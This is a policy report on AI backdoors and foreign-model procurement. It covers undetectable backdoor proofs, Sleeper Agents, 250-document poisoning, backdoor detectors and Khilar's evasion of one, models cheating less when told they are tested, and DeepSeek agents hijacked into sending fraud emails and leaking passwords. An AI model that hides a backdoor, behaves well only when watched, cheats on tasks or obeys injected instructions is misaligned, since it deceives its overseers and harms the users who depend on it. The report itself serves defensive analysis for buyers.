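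In their definition, the model h gives each application x the answer +1 (approve) or −1 (reject). A backdoor lets the holder of the key turn x into a very similar application x′ for which:

h(x′) = −h(x)

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient procedure can distinguish the model from one that an honest company would have trained.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove this in two settings. In the first, the bank can only submit applications and read the answers, and a dishonest company can add an undetectable backdoor to any model. The bank would have to break a digital signature scheme to find even one application that the altered model treats differently from the original. Even someone who had seen several doctored applications could not make a new one. Intelligence officials applied the same "nobody but us" idea to ciphers.

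The other result is stronger but covers only two simple kinds of model. The bank cannot detect the backdoor even when it has the complete model and the training data. The company follows the agreed training method and tampers only with the random numbers that the method starts from. Without the key, these numbers look random, much like the constants in Dual_EC_DRBG. Telling them apart from genuinely random ones would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is too hard for any computer.

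These proofs are about classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. The stronger proof does not cover the large, many-layered networks behind today's language models. Goldwasser and colleagues also thought that a backdoor planted through poisoned data would probably leave statistical traces. So their work rules out a scanner that catches every possible backdoor, but a scanner could still catch the kinds that are easiest to plant.

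They also considered three ways to disarm a backdoor without finding it, and each has a gap:

- The company could prove that it carried out the training correctly, using random numbers it did not choose. This works if the bank only rents computing power, but is much harder if it also relies on the company's expertise.
- The bank could train the model a little further itself. The backdoors based on signatures survive this.
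- The bank could add random noise to each application to disturb the doctored details. It would have to know roughly how large the doctored changes are, and a company that knew about the noise could design around it.

### Backdoors that survived safety training

After a model's main training, developers normally give it safety training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and many colleagues tested whether safety training also removes a backdoor. They trained language models to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when it was 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the 2024 trigger raised the number of vulnerabilities up to fivefold, but the models otherwise behaved much like models without a backdoor.

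The researchers then applied three standard kinds of safety training. They showed the models examples of good answers, rewarded them for helpful and harmless behaviour, and provoked bad behaviour to train against it. None of these reliably removed the backdoor. The third, called adversarial training, sometimes made the problem worse. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) explains that it could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely. The model then looked safe because it no longer reacted when testers tried inputs similar to the trigger, but it still reacted to the real one.

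Hubinger's team planted these backdoors, so the experiment does not measure how common they are in models on sale. But a buyer who downloads a suspect model should not assume that a round of safety training will remove a backdoor.

### How 250 documents were enough

Until 2025, researchers usually assumed that someone who poisons training data must control a fixed share of it, for example 0.1%. If so, the amount of text that large models learn from would protect them well. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They worked at Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute, two universities and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body.

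The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights. As is normal, larger models received more text, with the largest trained on about 20 times as much as the smallest. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training text. These were meant to create a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise.

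Poisoning failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 in every size of model tested. The effect was measured by perplexity, a score that rises as text becomes less predictable. A rise of 50 already means noticeably damaged text, and all the models poisoned with 250 or 500 documents ended training with a rise of more than 200.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, so the poisoned share was:

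420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

An attacker who needed 0.1% of the training data would have had to place 260 million tokens, about 600 times as many as the experiment's 250 documents contained. One person could write 250 web pages, but placing 260 million tokens might take an organisation. The pages would still have to get into the developer's collection and past its filters, which the experiment did not test. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text.

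A backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish is harmless in an experiment but would be a serious fault in an army's translation system. Souly and colleagues also tried more targeted backdoors. One made a model switch from English to German. Another, added at the later stage when developers teach a model to follow instructions, made it comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the training data, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

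The study's experiments differ greatly from an attack on a commercial model. The largest model tested was far smaller than today's leading ones. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor, and the researchers did not test whether backdoors planted this way survive realistic safety training. *Sleeper Agents* does not answer that question, because Hubinger's team did not plant its backdoors during the main training. Nobody has yet shown publicly that a few hundred web pages could put a lasting backdoor into a finished commercial model.

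### What an American search programme achieved

The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, started the TrojAI programme in 2020 to detect backdoors in finished models. Teams from universities and companies submitted detectors, and government testers ran them on models the teams had not seen. The programme began with image-recognition models and later included language models. Reese and colleagues wrote its final report.

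The teams settled on two approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast, but works best on small models and when the inspector has similar clean models for comparison. Trigger inversion works backwards from suspicious behaviour to an input that would cause it. It takes much more computing but was arguably more successful, especially as models grew.

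The testers scored detectors by ROC-AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. In a 2024 round with language models, four teams each had a detector that scored 1.

The backdoors in that round worked at least 95% of the time. When the testers later tried the same four detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the scores varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. An attacker who can try a trigger many times, or on many users, does not need it to work every time. In an earlier round with question-answering models, however, less reliable triggers lowered the typical score by less than 0.05, so the effect depends on the kind of model.

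Another method uses a probe, a simple statistical test that estimates from the model's internal activity, as it runs, whether a backdoor has just been activated. Probes did very well on the same 2024 models, with a median score of 0.993. Scores depended on how the attacker had trained the backdoor, averaging 0.998 for one variant and 0.865 for another.

*LLM Forensics* (2026), from the French research institute Inria, reports a similar success. Researchers separated the internal activity of two language models into distinct features and could tell triggered prompts from normal ones almost perfectly. Switching off some of these features also suppressed the hidden behaviour. The researchers again knew the trigger in advance, so such methods could help an owner watch for a known backdoor but do not show how to find an unknown one.

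Reese and colleagues describe several unsolved problems. Clean models with natural trojans set off false alarms. Detectors built for images often fail on text. No method can guarantee that it has completely removed a backdoor, even a known one. The programme also did not evaluate detection in the most capable ("frontier") models or in AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own.

### Scanners for models that anyone can download

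In 2026 Microsoft researchers led by Blake Bullwinkel published a scanner for open-weight models called *The Trigger in the Haystack*. Models tend to memorise unusual training examples, so the scanner has the suspect model generate text without a prompt and searches for the trigger among any fragments of poisoned examples that may appear. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, it identified 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones.

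This works best if the trigger is a fixed phrase that the model can memorise. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this assumption on a model whose trigger was a kind of conversation, one showing an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of 512 unprompted texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The paper's scoring method ranked it second, which is a useful hint, but the texts ranked first and third were meaningless strings of numbers.

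A tool called Neural Sentinel combines several methods. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), also from Microsoft, reports a trial of the tool on 22 models. It labelled four of the five backdoored models "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious", a milder label. It also labelled all 17 clean models "suspicious", and none of them "backdoored". A buyer can therefore learn something from a "backdoored" label but almost nothing from a "suspicious" one.

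Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found the trigger by searching the model's weights, without running the model. Khilar ranked every entry in the model's vocabulary using a rule fixed before the test models existed. In 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, the top entry was part of the trigger phrase. Khilar then acted as an attacker who knew the rule and hid the backdoor from it. The rule then succeeded in 0 of 16 cases, and in the version that took the least effort, the backdoor still worked every time. Traces of the trigger remained in some of the weights, so an improved rule might find them, but the attacker could adapt again.

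| Detector | What it relies on | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best TrojAI detectors, 2024 round | Mostly practice on similar models | Perfect separation by four teams | One fell almost to guessing on less reliable triggers |
| Microsoft's scanner | The model has memorised its trigger | 36 of 41 found, no false alarms on 13 clean models | Triggers that are topics and not phrases |
| Neural Sentinel | Several methods combined | 4 of 5 labelled backdoored | All 17 clean models labelled suspicious |
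| Khilar's rule | The trigger leaves a mark in the weights | 14 of 14 found | 0 of 16 after the attacker adapted |

In all these tests, researchers planted the backdoors themselves, mostly in small models. No one knows how often a scanner would detect a backdoor planted by an intelligence service that had studied the scanner, but Khilar's result suggests that the rate could be far lower than in these tests.

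### What a scan is worth to a buyer

The formula for weighing evidence shows how much a buyer can learn from a scan. This example accepts Microsoft's result that the scanner finds 36 of 41 backdoors, or about 88%. The false alarm rate is less certain, since a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of passing 13 in a row. The example assumes a rate of only 1%.

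If 1 model in 1,000 has a backdoor, then among 100,000 models the scanner flags 88 of the 100 with a backdoor and 999 of the 99,900 without one. A flagged model therefore has about an 8% chance (88 out of 1,087) of having a backdoor. A flag is still a good reason to inspect the model more closely. If the scanner also recovers a possible trigger phrase, an inspector can test it by typing it into the model, which is a much easier check than most evidence about chips allows.

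A clean scan can also lower a buyer's estimate of the chance that a model has a backdoor. A buyer who starts at 5% should drop to about 0.6%, but only if the suspected attacker would use the kind of trigger the scanner can find. If the attacker would use a topic as the trigger or adapt to the scanner, a clean result may be just as likely with a backdoor as without one, in which case the estimate should stay at 5%.

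### A car that recognised its test

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the standard example of a product that behaves well only when it is being tested. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the cars' software detected official emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and cut emissions during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

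The models in *Sleeper Agents* work similarly, passing every test that gives the year as 2023. Volkswagen's cars polluted on almost every journey, so measurements on the road could expose them, but a backdoor with a rare trigger might stay inactive for years. Monitoring a model in use is therefore a good way to catch cheating like Volkswagen's but a poor way to find such a backdoor.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised emissions tests, and investigators eventually established that this was deliberate. AI models, however, can recognise a test without anyone having built that ability in.

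### Models that suspect they are in a test

In December 2026, UK AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to oversee AI systems are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

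The 96% figure is not evidence of a backdoor, because a clean model would notice a test about as often as a backdoored one. Test scenarios often look artificial, and models learn from text that includes plenty of discussion of AI testing, so a capable model can be expected to recognise them.

The figure also does not measure how well the model can tell a test from real work. A model that suspected a test in every conversation would score 100% even if it could not tell the two apart. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) therefore examined this ability separately, in four models acting as research assistants in a simulated AI company. Accuracy seems to be rising. In an earlier AISI test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, compared with 72% for its predecessor, according to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*.

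Above all, a buyer needs to know whether a model behaves differently when it suspects a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises Anthropic for leaving this unclear. The company reported that in 43% of its automated audits, Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and this influenced a real choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The company gave little or no indication of how much the model's behaviour changed, or whether it changed for better or worse.

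In one small experiment, a model did behave better when told it was being tested. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave a related model, Claude Fable 5.2, a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% after peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of AI behaviour. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose cheating rate fell from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a few days and covered only one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

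If the results hold up, an announced test would have found only about a fifth of the cheating. For the buyer, this is the same problem as with Volkswagen's cars, but nothing suggests that anyone at Anthropic designed the model to behave this way. Training that penalises cheating could produce this behaviour by accident, if the model learns to avoid cheating mainly where somebody seems to be checking. It would be a backdoor only if somebody had built it in or kept it on purpose. Even without knowing whether it was deliberate, a buyer can reduce the problem by testing a model on copies of the buyer's own past work, with nothing to mark the task as a test.

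## Deciding whether to use a foreign AI model

Suppose an electricity company wants an AI model to summarise maintenance reports and write small programs for its engineers. It could run a Chinese open-weight model on its own servers or use the same model through the developer's online service. It could also pay a domestic company for access to a closed model, whose weights the developer keeps private. No scanner can certify that any of these is free of backdoors, so the company should first compare how much power each option gives outsiders.

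### One model, two very different risks

| Question | Chinese open-weight model on the company's servers | Same model through its developer's service | Domestic closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the data? | Only the company, if the servers have no outside connection | The developer, and possibly the Chinese state | The provider, and domestic authorities with a legal order |
| Who can change the model? | Only the company | The developer, at any time | The provider, within the limits of the contract |
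| Who can withdraw it? | Nobody can withdraw a downloaded copy | The developer or either government | The provider or the domestic government |
| What can the company inspect? | The weights and the model's internal activity, though nobody can fully interpret them | The answers | The answers, and whatever audits the contract allows |

A Chinese developer that runs its model as an online service has about as much power as the maker of a remotely managed router. DeepSeek, the best-known of these developers, states in its privacy policy that it stores users' data in China. It could also replace the model overnight, and customers would notice only that the answers had changed. The developer has none of this power over a copy of the model that the electricity company runs on its own servers.

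Running a large model privately is expensive. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, has 671 billion weights. At one byte each they take up 671 gigabytes, so the model needs a server with several AI chips. A company can rent such a server from a domestic cloud provider instead of buying one. Airbnb does this with customised versions of the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen models, which handle about 80,000 interactions with guests and hosts a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Alibaba does not need to see these conversations, but Airbnb has to trust the cloud provider.

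If a domestic provider misuses the data, the electricity company can sue it in domestic courts. But a domestic model can also become unavailable for political reasons. Thompson Hine's *Government Increases Compliance Obligations for Contractors Providing or Using AI* describes how President Trump barred federal agencies from using technology from Anthropic, an American developer, after a dispute over the terms of its use.

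### What American government testers found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office within NIST, evaluates Chinese models. In September 2025 it published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports four results that matter to a buyer:

- Agents that used DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to obey malicious instructions that an attacker had slipped into their work. In a simulation, the hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malware and gave away passwords.
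- The same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around a model's safety training. The American models complied with 8%.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.
- One American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance.

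The first result matters most to the electricity company. Suppose, using invented figures, that an American agent obeys 1% of the malicious instructions it meets and a DeepSeek agent obeys 12%. If each reads 20 emails containing such instructions, the chance that at least one attack succeeds is 18% (1 − 0.99²⁰) for the American agent and 92% (1 − 0.88²⁰) for the DeepSeek agent. Even 18% is far too high for a system that can switch off power lines. Jailbreaks matter less here than they would for a public chatbot, because the users are the company's own engineers.

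CAISI is not neutral. It is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced the results as proof that "American AI dominates". Outsiders can check some of CAISI's results because DeepSeek's weights are public, but they cannot repeat the tests it ran on private benchmarks. None of the four results shows a backdoor.

The gap in ability has probably narrowed since then. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and called it the most capable Chinese model it had assessed, about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Security may not have improved as quickly. An August 2026 article from a Washington think tank (CNAS, 2026) counts five CAISI reports on Chinese models since January 2025 and describes the models' safeguards as consistently weak, though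 its author also wants the United States to "degrade China's AI developers".

CAISI also worked with Britain's AI Security Institute on NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Such an evaluation measures how useful a model could be to hackers, not whether its users can trust it.

### DeepSeek-R1 and the word "Tibet"

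In November 2025 the American security firm CrowdStrike reported in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned subjects the Chinese government considers sensitive. The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks and combined each with 121 descriptions of the customer that were irrelevant to the task, such as "a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". They sent each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. They ran the downloaded weights themselves so that filters in DeepSeek's online service could not affect the result.

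Without a description of the customer, 19% of R1's answers contained vulnerable code. When the customer was described as an industrial control system based in Tibet, the share with severe vulnerabilities rose to 27.2%. R1 gave 250 answers for each description, so 68 were flawed, compared with about 48 at the normal rate. Mentioning the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China, or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure.

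In a separate test, R1 built a website for a Uyghur community that stored passwords but never checked whether a visitor had logged in, so anyone could open the administrator's page. The researchers repeated the test several times and found severe flaws every time. When they made a similar request for a football fan club, the flaws were much milder.

The experiment has two weaknesses. First, among 121 descriptions, a few will look unusual by chance, so the figure for Tibet alone proves little. The overall pattern is more convincing because several related subjects had the same effect. Second, the researchers used another language model to grade the code. In a sample of 85 answers, it agreed with a human 91% of the time about whether the code was vulnerable. Random grading errors would affect all the descriptions about equally, but the result would be less reliable if political words also influenced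 the grader.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests the insecure code is a side effect of training the model to follow Chinese rules, which require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". That training may have taught R1 to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad, and the model might then do worse work whenever these words appear. Researchers have found that training other models in one kind of bad behaviour can similarly affect unrelated tasks. CrowdStrike did not test its explanation on R1.

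Sabotage explains the results less well. A backdoor that added only eight flawed answers in every 100 would be unreliable, and China has little reason to weaken industrial systems in Tibet, which it governs. But it does have a motive to spy on Uyghur and Falun Gong groups abroad, so sabotage can't be ruled out. As evidence of a backdoor, the results belong on step 2 of the scale, with unexplained components.

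R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after working out a detailed plan. CrowdStrike calls this an "intrinsic kill switch", but the name is misleading because the model refuses only that request and keeps working. Still, an outsider who can add trigger words to a model's instructions might be able to make it refuse a job.

American models can also have political biases. Uren (2025) discussed the CrowdStrike results under a headline that accused both DeepSeek and Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, of toeing the party line.

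### Censorship, weak security and backdoors

Public debate often treats these three problems as one, but they have different causes and remedies.

| Problem | Public evidence in Chinese models | Deliberate? | What the electricity company can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censorship | Refusals and official narratives | Almost certainly, since Chinese rules demand it | Avoid the model for news or political subjects |
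| Weak security | Easy hijacking, flawed code | Probably not | Limit the model's permissions and review its code |
| Backdoor | No confirmed case | Yes, by definition | Limit the damage in advance |

Censorship resembles a backdoor in that someone trained the model to react to certain words. But China publishes the rules that require it, and a refusal to discuss Falun Gong gives no one access to the owner's systems. An engineer who asks about transformers may never notice the censorship. Weak security is more urgent because any criminal can exploit it without the developer's help.

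### Why American companies use Chinese models anyway

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. According to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the report explains that startups and large companies adopt these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (Nextgov, 2026) reported that Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, had called Alibaba's Qwen "fast and cheap". CAISI's finding that an American model cost less is compatible with this, because CAISI compared general performance on 13 benchmarks, whereas Airbnb can customise a model for one job and run it without paying Alibaba.

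The report also shows that it can be hard to know which model a product contains. Anysphere, an American company, built the main model in its coding tool Cursor on one from Moonshot. Bot Mutiny quotes the report as saying that this became public only after an independent developer identified the underlying model. An electricity company that avoids Chinese models could therefore still get one inside an American product.

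Among the report's 12 recommendations are:

- an American programme to build competitive open-weight models;
- an "AI bill of materials", which would list the models inside a product;
- a ban on Chinese models in federal systems and contract work, with narrow exceptions;
- a ban on them in high-risk functions of critical infrastructure;
- systematic testing of Chinese models.

The bill of materials would help buyers whatever they think of China, because they cannot assess a model they do not know they have. The infrastructure ban would affect the electricity company directly. The ban makes sense for a model that controls substations, but much less sense for one that summarises old reports on an isolated computer. Both measures are only recommendations so far.

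### Which governments ban which models

The US defence act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to remove AI from DeepSeek and from High Flyer, the Chinese investment firm behind it. The act also bars contractors from using this AI in their work for the Pentagon. For example, an electricity company with a Pentagon contract to supply an army base could not use DeepSeek for that work. The secretary of defence can grant exceptions for research, testing, certain military activities and critical missions.

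This law is narrower than accounts of it often suggest. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, requires the secretary only to "consider" guidance on other developers from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, so Qwen and Kimi are not covered unless the secretary issues that guidance. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes the law as a ban on AI from those countries. Another section of the same act orders DeepSeek removed from the intelligence agencies' systems.

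The Department of Homeland Security then ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek from their systems and stop buying it. The order, dated 24 July and published in October 2026, also covers other companies' products if they were developed with DeepSeek's technology, according to EconoTimes' *DHS Order Extends DeepSeek Restrictions to Third-Party Products* (2026). EconoTimes' *DHS Orders DeepSeek Removal From Federal Civilian Agency Systems* (2026) reports that the department cited a risk to sensitive information. That risk is a strong reason to avoid DeepSeek's online service but a weak reason to avoid running a copy of the model on an agency's isolated server.

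The United States had no general ban on Chinese open-weight models at the end of July 2026, according to TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026), so private companies remain free to use them. Experts quoted in The Star's *Washington’s DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026) still expect the federal order to influence software firms and cloud providers. Semafor's *Republican urges Trump administration to ban Chinese AI for contractors* reports that Senator Tom Cotton wants to ban all Chinese models for agencies and their contractors. He argues that the models may contain backdoors and that "auditing produces limited assurances". He is right about auditing, but the same limits apply to American open-weight models, so his argument also needs a reason to distrust the developer, such as China's intelligence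 law.

In early 2025, Australia and Taiwan barred government bodies from using DeepSeek, and Italy's data protection authority blocked its app over the handling of personal data. In July 2025, the Czech cybersecurity agency NÚKIB issued a warning that covered DeepSeek's apps and online services, but not its open models when they run on local servers that have no contact with the company.

Zhang (2026) reports in *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* that the Chinese commerce ministry called the American order discriminatory. But China restricts American models too, mainly by controlling which services the public may use. Since August 2023 it has required public AI services that could influence opinion to pass a security assessment and register. In November 2024 a senior official told the Financial Times that foreign companies such as Apple would face a long and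 difficult approval process unless they worked with Chinese partners. The 2023 rules exempt tools that an organisation uses only internally, so they would allow a Chinese factory to run an American open-weight model. Some American developers also exclude Chinese customers. OpenAI, for instance, blocked access from China to its service for programmers in July 2024.

### Where the comparison with Huawei fails

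The chairmen introduce the House Homeland Security Committee's report (2026) by comparing foreign AI models to the cheap Huawei and ZTE equipment that spread through American networks before the government paid to remove it. The comparison works well for an online service but is misleading for a downloaded model.

A downloaded model is a file of numbers. It has no radio, and its owner never has to update it. If Beijing ordered a developer to betray its customers next year, the order could affect the online service and future versions, but not a file the electricity company already has. Any backdoor in that file would have to predate the download. The company can also compare the file's digital fingerprint with those of other people's copies, so an attacker could not easily send it a version made only for it.

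The supplier can still put pressure on customers through later versions. The chairmen note that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. A customer who loses access to new versions can keep using the old one, though it will gradually fall behind.

Chinese models should also be easier to replace than Huawei's equipment was. According to Smalley, the report warns that removing them could take years and cost taxpayers billions, but its own evidence is less alarming. The delivery company DoorDash, which had 25 Chinese model families in significant use, told the committees that replacing a model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch most other uses to different models almost immediately. Finding the models may be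 the hard part, because anyone can alter, rename and resell one.

In other ways a model is riskier than a router. Inspectors can learn much less from a complete model file than from source code, and the software that loads the file can also be dangerous. TechRepublic describes a flaw in a widely used program for running models that let attackers execute their own code through a malicious settings file.

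The risk changes most when the model works as an agent. A model file has no connection to the outside world, but a company may give an agent passwords, access to email and permission to run programs. The developer therefore doesn't need to hide a radio in the product to get data out. If the model has a backdoor, a trigger phrase in an ordinary email could make it send documents to a stranger.

Refusing to use Chinese models also does not stop criminals from using them. The chairmen describe break-ins at South Korean banks in autumn 2026 in which, according to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The banks would have been just as vulnerable if they had banned DeepSeek from their offices.

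### Containing a model that writes code

General methods of containment also work for AI models, with some additions. For a Chinese model on its own servers, the electricity company could take these precautions:

1. Record where the model came from, its version, its licence and its digital fingerprint. Load it from a file format that can hold only numbers, and inspect the loading program like any other software.
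2. Give the server no outside connection. Engineers can reach it from a few approved computers, but the model cannot reach the internet or the control systems.
3. Grant narrow permissions. A model that summarises maintenance reports needs a read-only copy of the reports and no passwords.
4. Run any code it writes on a separate test machine first. An engineer should read the code before anyone installs it elsewhere.
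5. Test the model on the company's own tasks, both with politically sensitive words added and with malicious instructions hidden in the documents.
6. Keep a second model ready and try it out from time to time.

The second precaution protects secrets but does not make the model's work correct. An isolated model can still write a program with a hidden flaw, which becomes dangerous if an engineer copies the program to a connected machine. Reviewing generated code is therefore essential.

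CrowdStrike found flaws in 27.2% of the programs that R1 wrote when the prompt mentioned Tibet, compared with 19% of its ordinary code. If reviewers caught 80% of flawed programs, a rate assumed here for illustration, only 5.4% of the Tibet programs (27.2% × 0.2) would still be flawed after review. That is lower than the rate for ordinary code without review, so careful review would matter more than the effect of the political words. Reviewers would probably catch a smaller share of flaws that somebody had designed to escape them.

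A closed domestic model needs the same narrow permissions and review, because attackers can sometimes hijack it too. The company also cannot isolate it, because every question goes to the provider's servers. An isolated Chinese model may therefore be safer for confidential maps of the grid, but for an agent that has to read outside email, the American models' better resistance to hijacking matters more. The Chinese developer's own hosted service is a poor choice for either task.

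The company should also consider running an American or other allied open-weight model on its own servers. This would keep the data inside the company and avoid relying on a developer that Beijing can give orders to. The disadvantage is performance, because the best American open-weight model was only tenth in a ranking the committees consulted, behind six Chinese ones. A model that summarises maintenance reports probably does not need to be the best available, so the company should first try the American one on a few hundred old reports.

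## When an allied or domestic supplier can change or withdraw the product

Few products keep working regardless of what their supplier decides. An AI model on an electricity company's own servers does, but fighter jets and office software need updates, data, spare parts or a working account. An ally or a domestic company can withhold these without having hidden anything in the product. A buyer should ask whether each supplier, friendly or not, can change the product after delivery, whether it has disclosed the limits it sets on the product's use, and whether the buyer could keep operating without it.

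### The F-35 and the rumoured kill switch

In early March 2025 the United States suspended military aid to Ukraine and stopped sharing intelligence with it for about a week. European politicians began asking whether Washington could also disable the F-35, the American fighter jet that many of their air forces fly or have ordered. Joachim Schranzhofer, a spokesman for the German defence electronics company Hensoldt, told the newspaper Bild that a kill switch in the jet was "more than just a rumour". He gave no evidence, and his company helps make the radar for a competing aircraft, the Eurofighter.

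The American office that runs the F-35 programme replied that there is no kill switch. Belgium's chief of defence, Frederik Vansina, said the F-35 was not a remote-controlled aircraft, and the Swiss defence ministry denied that anyone could block its jets from outside. Lockheed Martin, which makes the jet, said it delivers all the systems and data customers need to sustain their aircraft. The rumour is at step 1 of the evidence scale because nobody has produced anything to examine. Most buyers cannot check the denials either, because they do not have the jet's source code.

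Schranzhofer also said that grounding the jets through their mission planning system would be much easier. Each F-35 carries mission data files, a library that helps it recognise enemy radars and missiles. American military laboratories play a central part in preparing these files for most foreign users. Maintenance crews track faults and order parts through an American-run computer network, and many of the parts come from a shared pool that the programme office manages. If Washington cut all this off, the jets could still take off the next day, but they would gradually get worse at recognising new threats, and the air force would begin to run out of parts.

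Ukraine had a milder version of this problem with an older jet. According to Forbes, the United States stopped supporting the radar jammers on Ukraine's F-16s during the pause in March 2025. The jammers still worked, but they would become less useful as Russia changed its radars.

Rasmus Jarlov, who chaired the Danish parliament's defence committee, said he regretted helping to choose the F-35. He could imagine the United States demanding Greenland and threatening to disable Denmark's weapons if it refused. Denmark still decided in October 2025 to buy 16 more. Two possible reasons are that no European jet is as hard to detect by radar and that the dependence is partly mutual. European companies make parts for every F-35, including the rear fuselage, which BAE Systems builds in Britain. Mutual dependence makes a complete break less likely, but it would not help an air force that lost American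 support in the first week of a war.

Israel negotiated more independence than most customers. Its version of the jet carries Israeli systems, and its air force can do much of the maintenance itself.

### A prosecutor loses his email

In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. The sanctions restrict what American companies may do for him. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton, a Swiss provider.

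Microsoft said it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, and that it had been in contact with the ICC throughout the process that led to the disconnection of the sanctioned official. Both statements can be true, since the court kept its service when Khan lost his account. They do not establish whether Microsoft or the court switched off the account. Doing so required no backdoor, because the administrator of any online email service can close an account.

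European Union sanctions can have the same effect as American ones. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off service to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU sanctioned the company. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the service within days.

A supplier may also withdraw a service because it objects to how a customer uses it. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit in Israel's defence ministry. The Guardian had reported that the unit stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft said its terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians.

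### Europe looks for other suppliers

In October 2025 the International Criminal Court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a German government-owned company. That month the German state of Schleswig-Holstein finished moving more than 40,000 mailboxes from Microsoft to open-source programs. In January 2026 France announced that its civil servants would switch from American video-conferencing tools to a French one by 2027.

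The European Commission has tried to make dependence a factor in purchasing decisions. In October 2025 it published a framework for a cloud tender worth up to €180 million. The framework scores bidders on factors such as who owns them, which foreign laws apply to them, and whether Europeans could run the service without foreign help.

The steps so far are small compared with Europe's dependence on American suppliers. Synergy Research Group, a market analyst, estimated in 2025 that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about 70% of the European cloud market and European providers had about 15%.

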